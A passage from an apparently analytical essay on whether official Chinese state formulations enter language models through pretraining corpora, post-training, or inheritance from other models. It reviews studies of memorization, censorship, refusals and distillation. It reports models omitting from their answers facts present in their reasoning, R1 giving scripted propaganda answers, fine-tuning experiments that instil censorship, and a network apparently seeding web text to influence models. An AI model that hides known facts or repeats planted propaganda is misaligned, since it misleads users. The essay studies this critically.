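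The median was 0.836 for state phrases and 0.002 for ordinary web phrases. Many of the web phrases were standard notices, such as the statement that an article represents only its author's views. In the sample, 44% of the web phrases had a single ending, compared with 6% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, but the models still completed them at least as often, which is a good answer to the objection.

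The same counts raise a problem for the paper's explanation that models remember state phrases because the state's coordination makes them so repetitive. In the sample, the median web opening appeared 3,469 times and the median state opening only 89 times. If repetition in CulturaX determined what models remember, they should have done much better on the web phrases. One possible reason they did not is that companies strip out standard notices more thoroughly than the makers of CulturaX did. Companies may also have collected more Chinese news. The gap between the two sets of phrases may therefore depend on data curation as well as on how much official text the web contains.

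A correct completion shows that the model's training data included the phrase, or something very close to it, but not at which stage of training. For these American models, pretraining is by far the most likely source, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any obvious reason to teach its models party slogans. But the phrases could also have entered later by accident. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese users often ask ChatGPT to write school essays and work documents about politics, so a company that trained a model on such conversations would also be training it on official phrases. The stage is even harder to infer for a Chinese company's model, because the company might want it to use the phrases.

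The researchers have since repeated the test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports much higher completion rates than for the older models, with rates for state phrases still at or above those for ordinary web text. A rise is expected, since larger models generally memorize more.

The size of the rise is hard to judge, however, because the procedure changed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the authors' companion website, the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The new scoring method uses the best match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to match. Comparing state and web phrases within one model is safer because both sets went through the same procedure.

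### Training a model on scripted news

A model that can finish a party sentence may not take the party's side when asked an open question. Waight and colleagues studied how a model answers such questions by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights. It had previously been trained on very little Chinese, and so probably on almost no Chinese state media.

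The researchers trained three versions of the model. They trained the first on scripted news and the second on unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. They trained the third on general Chinese web text from CulturaX, excluding documents that overlapped with state media. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones.

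They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Every copy then received the same fine-tuning on 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English, so it could answer questions. The baseline was Llama 2 with only this fine-tuning. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each copy's answers or the baseline's were more favourable to China on 144 Chinese-language questions about the country. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

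After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example contained at most 512 tokens, so the total was no more than about 3.3 million, which is very little by the standards of pretraining. The other two corpora also made the model more favourable, but less so. The versions' answers to one question after 64,000 examples show how far they diverged.

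| Further training | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy that "fully reflects people's democracy" |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| General web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |

Nobody had trained any of these models to defend the Chinese government after pretraining, so the experiment shows that corpus text can be enough to change a model's political answers. This counts against treating a pro-government answer as proof of political post-training. The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and when they had GPT-4o rate each answer separately.

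But the experiment exaggerates the effect the same text would have in a commercial model, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They trained the model on the scripted news last, and recent training text affects models more strongly. In a real corpus, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The effect also weakened when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. Commercial assistants get plenty of post-training in Chinese, so their developers may dilute the influence of state media without meaning to.

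The difference between scripted and unscripted news is also less clear than it looks, because the researchers matched articles on categories as broad as "local politics". The scripted set could have contained more praise of national leaders simply because it had more articles about them. Small models' answers are also unreliable. When asked whether China's local elections were fair, the version trained on general web text answered that they were and that China had a multi-party system.

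Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were but didn't count the official phrases in them, which is the main gap for the present question. "People's democracy" in the table is a party term, and a model trained on scripted news would probably use more such terms. The researchers could test this by counting the phrases in the answers they already have.

### How far the argument reaches

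Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media is the best explanation of their six studies taken together, including their findings that commercial models favour governments more in some languages than in others. They don't claim that any one study is decisive. They also admit that they cannot build the comparison they would most like to have, a commercial model trained on everything except state-influenced text.

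I would add that the case is much stronger for American models than for Chinese ones.

 

In a comparison of DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. If both companies trained on ordinary web text, that text can't explain the difference. Either DeepSeek's corpus contained far more official material or something in its later training made the model's answers more favourable to China.

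The paper predicts that an institution will influence models most when it produces a great deal of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce online and mostly confined to one country. Official formulations are consistent by definition. The language condition suggests that the echo may be stronger in some other languages than in Chinese, which has an enormous web.

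### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) provide data on state media beyond China in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open pretraining corpora, for pages from the websites of known state media and collected 118 million articles in 114 languages. They use "state media" broadly, to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and label each outlet as independent or controlled.

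State media make up 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. The share is only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, where other web text dilutes it. These shares do not directly measure propaganda. Norwegian Nynorsk's 7.7% share comes entirely from independent outlets, and the outlets classed as controlled include American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia. Still, a model trained on web text in languages such as Uyghur and Belarusian could pick up official phrases without its developer seeking them.

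The 0.2% for Chinese and the 1.64% in CulturaX measure different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on state media websites, while Waight and colleagues counted state wording wherever it appeared. Only about an eighth of the CulturaX matches came from known government or news sites, so a count by website would miss most of them.

State media's share of English-language web pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Among state media pages, however, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute a first jump, in 2016, to a doubling of pages from controlled outlets. The second, from late 2024, came mainly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. The 39% and 93% figures apply 2025 labels to every year, which puts the American broadcasters in the controlled group throughout. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

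A publisher that blocks crawlers to protect its journalism therefore leaves state-controlled outlets with a larger share of the news that models learn from. The imbalance can be severe on some subjects. In the part of the dataset that Li and colleagues analysed for Russia and Ukraine, state-controlled Russian outlets had 215,984 English-language articles, while Ukrainian outlets had 4,066. A Russian article says that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one says that Russia annexed it.

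R1 produced the Taiwan sentence in English, and Chinese state media account for 2.35 million pages in the English corpus, more than five times as many as in all the other languages together. A model can therefore learn the official English wording directly, without translating it from Chinese.

Some governments may now be publishing text for web crawlers to collect. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, the public web archive behind both CulturaX and FineWeb, contains material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items with the help of AI tools. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models. If a phrase planted this way reached a model, it would still be a corpus echo, because the developer did not seek it.

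A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up official wording while answering. When Li and colleagues gave four models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the models' answers shifted towards that country's claims. Anyone using phrases to study a model's training should therefore turn web search off.

### Removing state text

If official phrases come from the corpus, a developer should be able to reduce them by removing their sources. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt by their employer, the Latvian company Tilde. The company built an open model for 34 European languages from CulturaX, FineWeb-2 and other sources, and wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of it.

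Tilde began by blocking websites linked to propaganda, including sites banned in the EU, but still found Russian text with strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian content in what was left. This fits the CulturaX results, where most state wording was on sites that no such list would include. Tilde then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words that tended to occur together, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

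The second filter selects text by subject, regardless of who wrote it or whose wording it uses. A report by an exiled Russian journalist who calls the invasion of Ukraine a war would fall into the same cluster as a government statement about the "special military operation", and the filter would remove both. An article about grain prices that used the official term in passing might remain.

Whether such a removal can be detected depends on what else the model knows. If a large model can describe the war in detail and completes ordinary Russian phrases well, but fails on the government's stock sentences, selective removal of state text would be a good explanation. If the model also knows little about the war, the developer may have cut the whole subject, as Tilde did, or may never have had much text about it. Tilde tested its base model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions,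 which would not reveal such a gap.

A phrase can also be missing for more ordinary reasons. A small model memorizes less, and filters meant to remove duplicates or machine-made text can remove official wording by accident. Post-training can teach a model to avoid a phrase it still knows. In the completion test, the models refused an average of 63 state phrases and 40 web phrases. An investigator who counted these refusals as failures would have recorded phrases as missing even though the refusals had nothing to do with the corpus.

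Even so, the absence of these phrases can be more revealing than their presence. Ordinary web crawls contain so much official Chinese text that a large model trained on them should be able to reproduce the common formulations, whatever its developer wanted, and if it can't, something must have kept them out.

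## The view that developers install the phrases after pretraining

R1's answers favour China far more than GPT-4o's do, and many people attribute this to post-training. On this view, DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals teach their models to handle political questions in the official way because the Chinese government would punish them if they didn't.

Companies have a motive to make models use official phrases, but it is harder to establish that they do so in post-training, since they could also do it by choosing a corpus or building a filter. In addition, most studies have counted refusals, which may have little to do with phrases.

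### What the Chinese rules require

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to uphold "core socialist values". It also bans many kinds of content, including anything that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. It does not prescribe any wording, so in principle a company could comply by having its model explain the government's position on Taiwan without using the official phrases.

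The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop a model but don't offer it to the public there. Before releasing a service that could sway public opinion, a provider must pass a security assessment and register the service's algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

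*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, begins with detailed rules for the corpus. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must then filter what it has collected, using keywords, classification programs and manual checks, and combine any foreign text "reasonably" with domestic text. The standard defines a corpus to include data for both pretraining and later training.

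Other clauses require the company to make the safety of the output one of its main criteria during training, and to check what users type to guide the model towards "positive" content. When it finds a problem in a running service, it must correct the model through targeted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. TC260 also calls for a keyword library, a bank of test questions and a separate bank for testing refusals.

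The successor is a full national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It keeps the 5% limit and requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. The test applies to the model's raw output, before any other processing, so a company can't pass by filtering what an unsuitable model produces. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples as one way to reach the target.

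The standard also limits refusals. A model should decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and should answer all others. This gives companies a reason to use official formulations, though the rule never mentions them. If a model has to answer a question about Taiwan and the answer must contain none of the listed risks, the safest wording is what the party has already approved. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu all helped to draft the standard. But it appeared in April 2025, three months after R1, so it can't be the reason for R1's Taiwan sentence.

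A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), has separate chapters for the two kinds of data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated an earlier draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The translators note in their introduction that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A company that removed such criticism from its corpus would raise the share of official wording in what remained, without writing any example answers.

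The CAC's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign describes companies changing different parts of the process. Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources for its corpus and set strict standards for its web crawling, while 360 and DeepInsight improved the filters that recognise and block sensitive content. The rules give companies a motive to shape political answers, but they apply to every stage, so showing that developers install the phrases after pretraining requires evidence from the models themselves.

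### Refusals and wrong answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations, but obtained fewer from Baidu's Ernie Bot.

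The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five foreign models, from OpenAI and Meta's Llama 2 family, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The accuracy results are less clear-cut. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at around 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had 8.32%, within the foreign models' range of 6% to 10%.

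Pan and Xu then considered whether training text could explain the refusals. They reasoned that if it did, models would refuse more often in Chinese than in English. The models did, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, about topics that Baidu's censored search engine covers. If the Chinese models had refused because they were technically weak, they should have refused these questions roughly as often as the more sensitive ones.

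This is good evidence against the idea that the models simply absorbed their caution from Chinese web pages. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the caution came from a corpus the company had screened, because the screening rules apply to text in every language.

ChatGLM's typical refusal was "I'm very sorry, as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". Newspapers and government websites don't normally use this wording, so it very probably came from post-training or from a filter. The same reasoning doesn't apply to "sacred territory", which they print all the time.

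ChatGLM is the only one of the four Chinese models that predates the Interim Measures, and it refused least. This fits the view that regulation caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might explain the result just as well. They describe their study as observational and say it does not establish a causal link between regulation and censorship.

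Pan and Xu also reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so some refusals may have come from filters. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suspect a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong was the cause. A crude keyword filter could make that kind of mistake.

Pan and Xu quote an answer that contains official phrases, though they did not count such phrases. When they asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, it replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and was creating a "clean" online space. The answer left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

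Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The first model gave an official account, whereas the second seems to have learned nothing about Liu. Heavy screening of the corpus could cause this gap, but a weak model might also make the mistake without any censorship. Pan and Xu's measure counts both answers as inaccurate, though they probably have different causes.

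### Measuring the wording

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, came closer to measuring official formulations. Most of them work at Taiwan AI Labs. They turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions with no names, places or dates. For example, a story about layoffs at one factory might become a question about the effects of corporate downsizing. They put the questions to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English, Simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan).

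GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five features of Chinese propaganda, including formulaic language such as "New Era", "Chinese-style modernization" and "Community of Shared Future for Mankind". GPT-4o could also give points for a style that closely resembled state media, even without a recognisable slogan. An answer counted as propaganda if it scored at least 1 on any feature.

| Language of the question | R1 answers counted as propaganda | o3-mini-high answers counted as propaganda |
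|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that R1's rates in Chinese are about one and a half times as high as o3-mini-high's. In Simplified Chinese, GPT-4o flagged 82 of R1's answers and 58 of o3-mini-high's. But o3-mini-high's answers also included diplomatic stock phrases such as "win-win cooperation" and "core interests", which OpenAI is unlikely to have taught it. If its rate is roughly what ordinary training text produces, such text could account for about 70% of R1's total.

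The remaining difference is 24 answers out of 1,200, and the scoring is too imprecise to make this strong evidence. In a small check, a human annotator disagreed with about a fifth of GPT-4o's propaganda labels for R1. The published rates also combine all five features, so they don't show how often either model used slogans. The models differed much more clearly in anti-American content, which GPT-4o flagged in 5% of R1's Simplified Chinese answers and none of o3-mini-high's.

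The questions may also hide the effect of post-training. Huang and colleagues removed the names and places that make a question politically sensitive, and a company would have little reason to write special training examples about corporate downsizing. The study therefore measures the official language that appears in ordinary answers better than it measures the language a model uses about Taiwan.

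Some of it did appear in ordinary answers. In Simplified Chinese, GPT-4o flagged 7.41% of R1's answers on culture and entertainment and 8.33% of those on tourism, though o3-mini-high's rate for tourism was also 8.33%. When asked in Simplified Chinese how cultural events might help to revive a regional economy, R1 cited only Chinese projects and mentioned jointly building "cultural symbols". In Traditional Chinese, it cited an art festival in Japan, a film festival in South Korea and an arts centre in Taiwan.

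Huang and colleagues counted added phrases for only one question, about education and national modernisation, which already contained five terms they considered official. In Simplified Chinese, they counted 13 additions by R1, including "national rejuvenation", and two by o3-mini-high. Several of R1's additions are names of government programmes, such as the Strong Foundation Plan, which a well-informed answer might mention anyway. In Traditional Chinese, one of o3-mini-high's two additions was "core socialist values", the phrase in Article 4. A count of added phrases for all 1,200 questions would be much more useful than the overall propaganda rates.

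### Comparing R1's reasoning with its answers

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara looked for information that R1 included in its written reasoning but left out of its answer. If a fact appears in the reasoning, the model's corpus cannot have lacked it, so something later must have led the model to omit it from the answer.

Researchers asked DeepSeek's R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had deleted. Twelve topics produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, the reasoning used words from the topic but the final answer used none of them. This is reasonable evidence of suppression after pretraining, although the researchers used DeepSeek's own interface and so could not rule out a filter.

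Their evidence about official language is much weaker. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, treated V3's response as the answer R1 should have given, and compared the words in the two answers. On broad topics, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 in 49 cases and less often in 17. It also favoured "enhance", "influence" and "face". All four words are among the 500 most frequent in the *People's Daily* between 1998 and 2018, which the researchers take as a possible sign of propaganda.

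None of the four is an official formulation. The most frequent words in any newspaper are mostly general, and a company report might well use all four. Wang's objection to counting the word "security" in a party document applies here too.

V3 is also a doubtful standard of comparison. The words found in its responses but not in R1's include "suggestion", "improve", "objective" and "dimension", which one might use when commenting on a draft. V3 received a piece of reasoning with no other instruction, so it may sometimes have reviewed the reasoning when the researchers expected it to answer the question. They could check this by reading a sample of V3's responses.

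### Evidence from DeepSeek's weights

The best evidence for post-training comes from R1. Besides collecting 10,030 prompts, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, at two-thirds.

They then gave the original 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3. It produced template-like answers favourable to China for 12.92% of them and refused another 0.48%. DeepSeek developed R1 and V3 from the same base model, so both had the same pretraining corpus. Any large difference between them should come from what DeepSeek did after pretraining.

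These figures probably overstate the difference. Since the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored, almost any other model would have done better on them. They also used missing reasoning to identify censorship in R1, but could not do this for V3, which does not write out its reasoning in the same way. Running V3 on the 2,880 fresh questions would give a fairer comparison. But even a much smaller gap would be hard to attribute to a corpus the two models share.

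DeepSeek taught R1 in post-training to reason before answering. When R1 skips this step on questions about Taiwan, the most likely explanation is that its post-training included political questions paired with ready-made answers and no reasoning. DeepSeek has not published any such examples, so this remains an inference.

An experiment by Naseh and colleagues makes this view more plausible. They fine-tuned one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. As the researchers added more censored answers, the model also began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions. A few dozen examples can thus produce both habits seen in R1.

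R1 also behaved this way in languages other than English and Chinese. When the researchers translated their prompts, it censored its replies to 81% of them in Korean and 61% in Farsi, nearly always with template answers. Chinese state media publish far less in those languages than in English, so official text in Korean and Farsi is a poor explanation. A better explanation is that R1 learned the behavior in Chinese or English and carried it over to other languages.

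*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports relevant reasoning from R1 on all but 12 of its topics, which is hard to reconcile with these results. That study used DeepSeek's interface and asked R1 to "comment" on a topic, while Naseh and colleagues ran the weights themselves and asked specific questions. Either difference might matter. Until someone runs both sets of prompts in both settings, it will remain unclear how regularly R1 skips its reasoning.

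### Whether refusals and phrases have the same cause

Much of the case for post-training rests on refusals, and it applies to official phrases only if both come from the same training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that accept images as well as text, and measured refusals separately from what they call state-aligned framing, meaning answers that advance the government's account of a subject.

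| Model | State-aligned framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Some of this framing uses official phrases. For example, models described detention facilities in Xinjiang as a "vocational skills education and training center" and called the flag of the Republic of China "a flag of Taiwan Province". Anyone who counted only refusals would have concluded that Qwen was becoming less censored.

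One would expect this trend if Alibaba had trained its models to answer sensitive questions safely instead of declining them, as the 2025 standard requires. But Yang and colleagues did not examine the training, and other changes could also explain the trend. The newer models are slightly larger, and their typical answers are about four times as long, which leaves more room for a statement that favours the government. They may also have memorized more official text.

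The measure also depends on judgements about framing, and three human experts agreed only moderately on these. Claude Opus 4.7, which supplied the main scores, found fewer than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates may be higher. The difference between Chinese and foreign models is less certain. Chinese models produced more state-aligned framing according to both AI judges, but the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 depending on the judge, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

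Refusals can also follow a different political logic from official phrases. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese models, when asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, refused more often if the request involved organising people, even in support of the government. A model trained only to promote the party should help with a rally in its favour. The refusals seem aimed at preventing collective action of any kind, which is also a priority of Chinese internet censors.

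Liu and colleagues changed only the city names and the word for the government in some requests, and found that Chinese models refused more often when the city was in China. General caution does not easily explain such a specific pattern, but they say their design cannot show whether the pattern came from pretraining data, post-training, explicit safety policies or a mixture. Chinese models also seemed especially likely to refuse political requests, but with only four Chinese and four American models, this result could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24).

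Differences between corpora add to the difficulty. Chinese companies have to screen their sources and balance foreign text with domestic text, so Chinese and American models differ in pretraining as well as post-training. A comparison between DeepSeek and OpenAI therefore can't separate the effects of the two stages, however many questions the researchers ask. The comparison between R1 and V3 avoids this problem, so it is more valuable than the larger studies, despite its flaws.

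R1's sentence about Taiwan can't show where the model learned the words. DeepSeek's staff may have written example answers containing "sacred territory", or copied them from official documents. They could also have trained R1 to give the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and left the phrasing to the model, which would already have learned the official wording in pretraining. The sentence would be an installed formulation in either case, but the second could have happened without anyone at DeepSeek typing the phrase.

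## The view that the phrases are inherited from another model

DeepSeek developed R1 from its own base model, so an investigator can start by looking for the cause of the Taiwan sentence within the company. But most developers adapt a model that someone else has released, or train on text that someone else's model has written. Either shortcut can introduce official phrases that the developers didn't seek and may not notice.

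If a model inherited a phrase, its parent model must have learned it from its corpus, its developer or a parent of its own, so inheritance doesn't explain where the phrase first came from. But it greatly changes what one can conclude about the second model's developer, who may have used no state media and written no political examples. Ko traces official wording to propaganda or web text and leaves out the possibility of inheritance.

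### Weights and outputs

A developer who fine-tunes an open model starts with everything that model has already learned. Fine-tuning on medical notes or customer-service chats is unlikely to change what the model writes about Taiwan. Building on open models is very common. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, report that developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, which has overtaken Meta's Llama as the leading open base model.

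Developers can remove inherited phrases from a model, but they have to look for them. The American company Perplexity wanted a version of R1 without the censorship, so it identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them and trained the model further. When Naseh and colleagues tried their prompts on the retrained model, they found none of R1's template answers or refusals. A hospital or a software firm that adapted R1 would have no reason to do this extra training.

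The other route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects the teacher's answers to a large set of prompts and fine-tunes the student to predict them token by token. If one of the answers calls Taiwan "sacred territory", the student learns the phrase just as it would from a newspaper. A model can also learn another model's phrases by accident, since people post chatbots' answers on the web and crawlers collect them.

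Many models inherit both weights and training data from other models. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a programming model, has weights from Alibaba and was trained on answers from several models, including DeepSeek's R1 and a larger Qwen. The prompts for those answers came from OpenAI's o3-mini. If X-Coder produced an official phrase, its makers would be among the less likely sources.

### CKIP-Llama-2-7b

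In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, had to withdraw a chatbot that named Xi Jinping as the country's leader. Its Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP) Lab had put the model, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, online three days earlier. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that the model also gave 1 October, the mainland's National Day, as the date of National Day, and that users said it gave the mainland's anthem too. Xu Xuan (徐铉, 2023), a reporter for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, asked which country Taiwan belonged to, and the model answered "China". When Xu restricted it to its more probable words, it answered "the People's Republic of China".

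Academia Sinica said the project aimed to improve how Llama 2 handled traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. It named three main sources of training text: Wikipedia in traditional Chinese, abstracts of Taiwanese theses, and the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project (COIG), a collection of instructions with example answers. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) reports that the project also used a second set of examples, dolly-15K, and that the researcher had simply converted both sets from simplified characters. It calls both sets mainland Chinese, but this is wrong for dolly-15K, which the American company Databricks produced in English. The lab must therefore have used a translation.

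Converting the characters does not change the words. The sociologist Liu Yu-cheng (劉育成), interviewed by Chen (陳宣予, 2023) in *AI的價值觀* ("The values of AI"), said of the CKIP model that the mainland's vocabulary and preferred expressions all remain after conversion. An official phrase would keep its wording but appear in a script that makes it look Taiwanese.

Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at Academia Sinica, gave a different explanation, telling the Liberty Times that the model had been exposed to Chinese web content through Llama 2. If so, the answers came from the base model's weights. But Llama 2 was trained on very little Chinese text of any kind. Lee was also working on TAIDE, a government-backed Taiwanese model partly built on Llama 2, so if he was right, his own project had the same problem. Anyone could have tested his explanation by asking Llama 2 the same questions without the lab's additions.

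The political answers don't show which of these accounts is right. Any large body of mainland Chinese text, whether web pages or example answers, would teach a model that National Day falls on 1 October. The model gave a much more revealing answer when a user asked who had created it. It said that Fudan University's natural language processing lab and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed it together, that its birthday was 7 February 2023 and that its nationality was Chinese.

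Theses and encyclopedias don't contain sentences like this. The reply can't have come from Llama 2's pretraining either, because Meta's data for that stage ended in September 2022. It reads like an example answer for another assistant, and the details fit MOSS, a chatbot that the Fudan lab released in February 2023. The fine-tuning data therefore most likely contained text written by or for a mainland chatbot. This conclusion rests on one user's report, which reached Xu through Taiwan's Central News Agency. Xu asked the model the same question on the day it was withdrawn and got no reply.

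The case is weaker evidence about official formulations than its fame suggests, because none of the answers that the press reported contains one. The answer that best identified a source was not about politics. The case does show that a Taiwanese lab with a small budget could unintentionally pick up a mainland standpoint from ready-made data. It strictly counts as inheritance from another model only if a model wrote the examples. If people at Fudan wrote them, the CKIP lab took over another developer's training data, which has much the same effect.

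### Models distilled from R1

A better-documented case dates from 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1's training pipeline. If distillation passed on everything about the teacher model, the smaller models should have censored the same prompts as R1.

R1's censorship hardly transferred to the models DeepSeek distilled from it. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their prompts to each of these students, and between 0.15% and 0.30% drew a censored response, or about 15 to 30 prompts. At most seven of these responses from any student were template answers without reasoning, which is how R1 usually responds. In most of the others, the student wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, and then refused or gave a template-like answer. Many concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ko nevertheless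 cites this study for the claim that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it.

The students' training data probably explains this. DeepSeek was trying to pass on R1's ability to reason, and presumably few of the 800,000 samples concerned Chinese politics. Naseh and colleagues think the samples may have accidentally included a few censored answers. One student's refusal supports this, because the student named its source, as the CKIP model did. When asked about Tiananmen Square, it began its reasoning by introducing itself as "DeepSeek-R1, an AI assistant independently developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", and then declined to answer.

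The figures don't show how often the students used official phrases. An answer that reasoned at length and then called Taiwan an inalienable part of China might not have counted as censored. The researchers have the students' answers and could search them for the phrases.

Distillation does transfer such behaviour when the data includes it, as the experiment with 30 of R1's answers about Taiwan showed. That training left the small Qwen model's maths and science scores about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the change. Training on ten randomly chosen template answers from R1 produced a censorship rate of 82%, and replacing all ten with the same fixed refusal raised it to 98.5%. The researchers suggest that a model learns a fixed response more easily. If so, official formulations should pass from teacher to student more readily than looser wording with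 the same message, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A teacher model can also pass on text that its developer wrote. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models readily reproduce examples from their own post-training, often with small changes such as different numbers in a maths problem. By a conservative estimate, a search for matching characters would have missed nine-tenths of these reproductions. The researchers studied open models whose makers had published their post-training data, because they could not have checked for matches without it.

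Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation amounts to indirect training on the teacher's original data. An earlier study, *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), found that a student can pick up enough of its teacher's peculiarities to reveal whether certain examples were in the training data. So if DeepSeek wrote example answers with official wording, a student could learn near-copies of them even if its developer had never seen the originals. The same phrase would then be an installed formulation in R1 and an inherited one in the student.

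### Testing whether one model descends from another

An investigator can compare two models' weights directly if both sets are public, but not if a company offers either model only as an online service. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights, even on the same corpus. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. But this comparison can't detect distillation, because the student learns from the teacher's text and shares none of its weights.

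Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only the models' answers. Suppose that *f* is the suspected parent and *g* the model under investigation. The tester also chooses several control models, *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, which resemble *f* in purpose and ability but are certainly not ancestors of *g*. The test then runs as follows:

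1. Draw *T* short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation.
2. Give every prompt to every model and record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate *μ*, the share of prompts on which *f* and *g* produce the same token, and *μ*ᵢ, the same share for *g* and each control *c*ᵢ.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that *μ* ≤ *μ*ᵢ, meaning that *g* agrees with the suspected parent no more often than with that control.
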